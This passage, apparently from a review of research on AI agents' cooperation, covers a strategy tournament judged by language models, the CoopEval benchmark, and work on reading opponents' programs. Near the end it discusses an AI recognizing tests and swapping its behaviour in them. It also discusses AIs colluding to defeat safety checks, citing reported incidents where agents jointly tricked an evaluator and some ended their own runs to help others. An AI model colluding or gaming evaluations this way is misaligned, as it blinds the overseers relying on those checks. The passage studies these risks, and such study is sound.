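| Strategy | Whom it shares with | How many it shares with | How many share with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those that would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators that are not too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
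| Chivalry | Those that would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Those that show a norm of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Those that seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Those whose decisions depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
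| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | No one | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

A player loses 0.68 points each time it shares and gains 3.43, about five times as much, each time another player shares with it. A strategy therefore does well if it gets others to share with it, even if it must often share in return. Selfish never shared, and only Generous shared with it. Three strategies accepted Generous's shares and gave nothing back, because their rules exclude players that share unconditionally. Conditional cooperators avoided both problems.

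The payoffs in Glass's game favour cooperation more than the others used here. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 points by exploiting a cooperator, and mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points more than mutual defection. In Glass's game, exploiting a cooperator gains 0.68 points, and mutual cooperation earns 2.76 more than mutual defection. But the advantage of conditional cooperators does not depend on the ratio of these gains. When Glass kept the 81 decisions fixed and varied the payoffs, cooperative strategies came to dominate a simulated population whenever two sharers clearly did better than two takers.

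Cooperation coalition and Chivalry are both meant to promote cooperation, but they take from each other. Cooperation coalition penalizes Generous because unconditional sharing makes exploitation profitable, and Chivalry penalizes anyone who takes from Generous. In Glass's population model, about 80% of random starting mixes ended with equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no Generous players. The rest ended with a mix in which Chivalry protected Generous. Nearly all players cooperated in both cases, so little was at stake in the conflict between the two strategies.

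Glass checked the decisions by having two other models repeat them. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. Claude Fable 5's safety filters wrongly flagged Chivalry's text as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight decisions, so another Claude model made those. The five disputed decisions were all borderline judgements about how a strategy classifies others. For example, Cooperation coalition took from Anti-exploiter and Universalizability, although neither shares with Selfish, and the models disagreed about whether its rule required it to take. Such a misreading makes the recipient lose five times as much as the taker gains, so authors have a strong reason to write strategies that nobody can misread.

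The judge also had to decide what happens when Mirror meets its own copy, which the text left open. Each copy shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are equally consistent. FairBot faces a similar circularity, but Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate. Mirror came with no such proof, and the judge chose sharing partly because of the strategy's resemblance to tit for tat. The other two models made the same choice, which is encouraging because two AIs that interpreted the texts separately would need to resolve the question the same way. But in Glass's game a single judge interpreted both texts and carried out the result, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

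### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to help AIs cooperate other than making their strategies visible. It tested six language models, counting Gemini 3 Flash twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each was told to maximize its own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which self-interest works against the common good.

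On this benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defected in single rounds, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, often cooperated. Glass describes the benchmark as showing that models that reason better defect more readily in a single round, but Tewolde and colleagues attribute that finding to earlier work.

The researchers then added one aid at a time.

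1. With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
2. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. In a more detailed version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
3. With a mediator, players could hand their decision to a third party whose complete plan was public. A typical plan might cooperate if everyone delegated and defect otherwise.
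4. With a contract, players agreed on payments to each other that depended on their moves.

The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The scores in the table are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after the more successful models had spread through a simulated population.

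| Aid to cooperation | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple version | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, detailed version | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All four aids can in theory support full cooperation, but some worked far better than others. More information didn't always help, since players who saw the detailed records cooperated slightly less. The two most effective aids relied on commitments that the rules enforced. Selection also had a large effect. Without any aid, it eliminated the few cooperative players, but with a mediator, a contract or repetition, it favoured models that cooperated when doing so would benefit them.

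Tewolde and colleagues did not test program games, which they list as future work, so nobody can yet say how visible strategies compare with these four aids. But a mediator with a public plan closely resembles the readable negotiators proposed after Hotz's debate. Players can see exactly what it will do, and it controls the moves of everyone who delegates. In the prisoner's dilemma and one of the other games, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators. The models did this without seeing each other's weights or strategies. The main difficulty was that the two weakest models often did not delegate even when a good mediator was available.

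Glass suggests that models defect in single rounds partly because they can't read their opponents' strategies, and that the same reasoning would lead them to cooperate if they could. That is plausible, but the models in Glass were applying other players' strategies and had no points of their own to win. A direct test would have the benchmark's models play the same games with binding strategies that their opponents can read.

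### When agents see only part of a strategy

In the experiments with visible strategies, agents read code or ordinary text, not weights, and the rules bound each player to what it had submitted. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why it is hard to build a network that takes another network's weights as input. First, the reader has to be large enough to take in the other's weights, so if each is to read the other, each has to grow whenever the other does. Second, very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, rearranging the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the network's outputs. The reader would have to learn to ignore all such differences, and Lin and colleagues know of no workable way to do this. An AI could avoid both problems by using separate tools to examine the other's weights, but it would then be limited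 by what those tools can find.

Partial knowledge may still be useful. In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. A modified FairBot adds up the probabilities of the candidates it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total is high enough. This change lets an opponent exploit it, because the real program may be one of the candidates it could not prove would cooperate. In experiments with a small set of handwritten programs, better information led to more cooperation, with narrow exceptions. This held both in the most cooperative equilibrium and in populations where successful programs spread.

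Seeing information about an opponent's program can help players cooperate only if it reveals something about how the program will behave. Suppose both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the game then has the same equilibrium outcomes as one in which neither player sees anything (leaving aside strategies that mix programs at random). In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. An AI that can recognize tests can make this kind of substitution if its partner knows only how it behaves in them.

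Duclaux and colleagues mainly want to prevent cooperation, because some safety methods rely on AIs to check or challenge each other. They suggest that developers could make collusion less likely by controlling what these AIs can learn about each other. But AIs may also collude without a formal way to inspect each other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for an agent that cares only about its own result.
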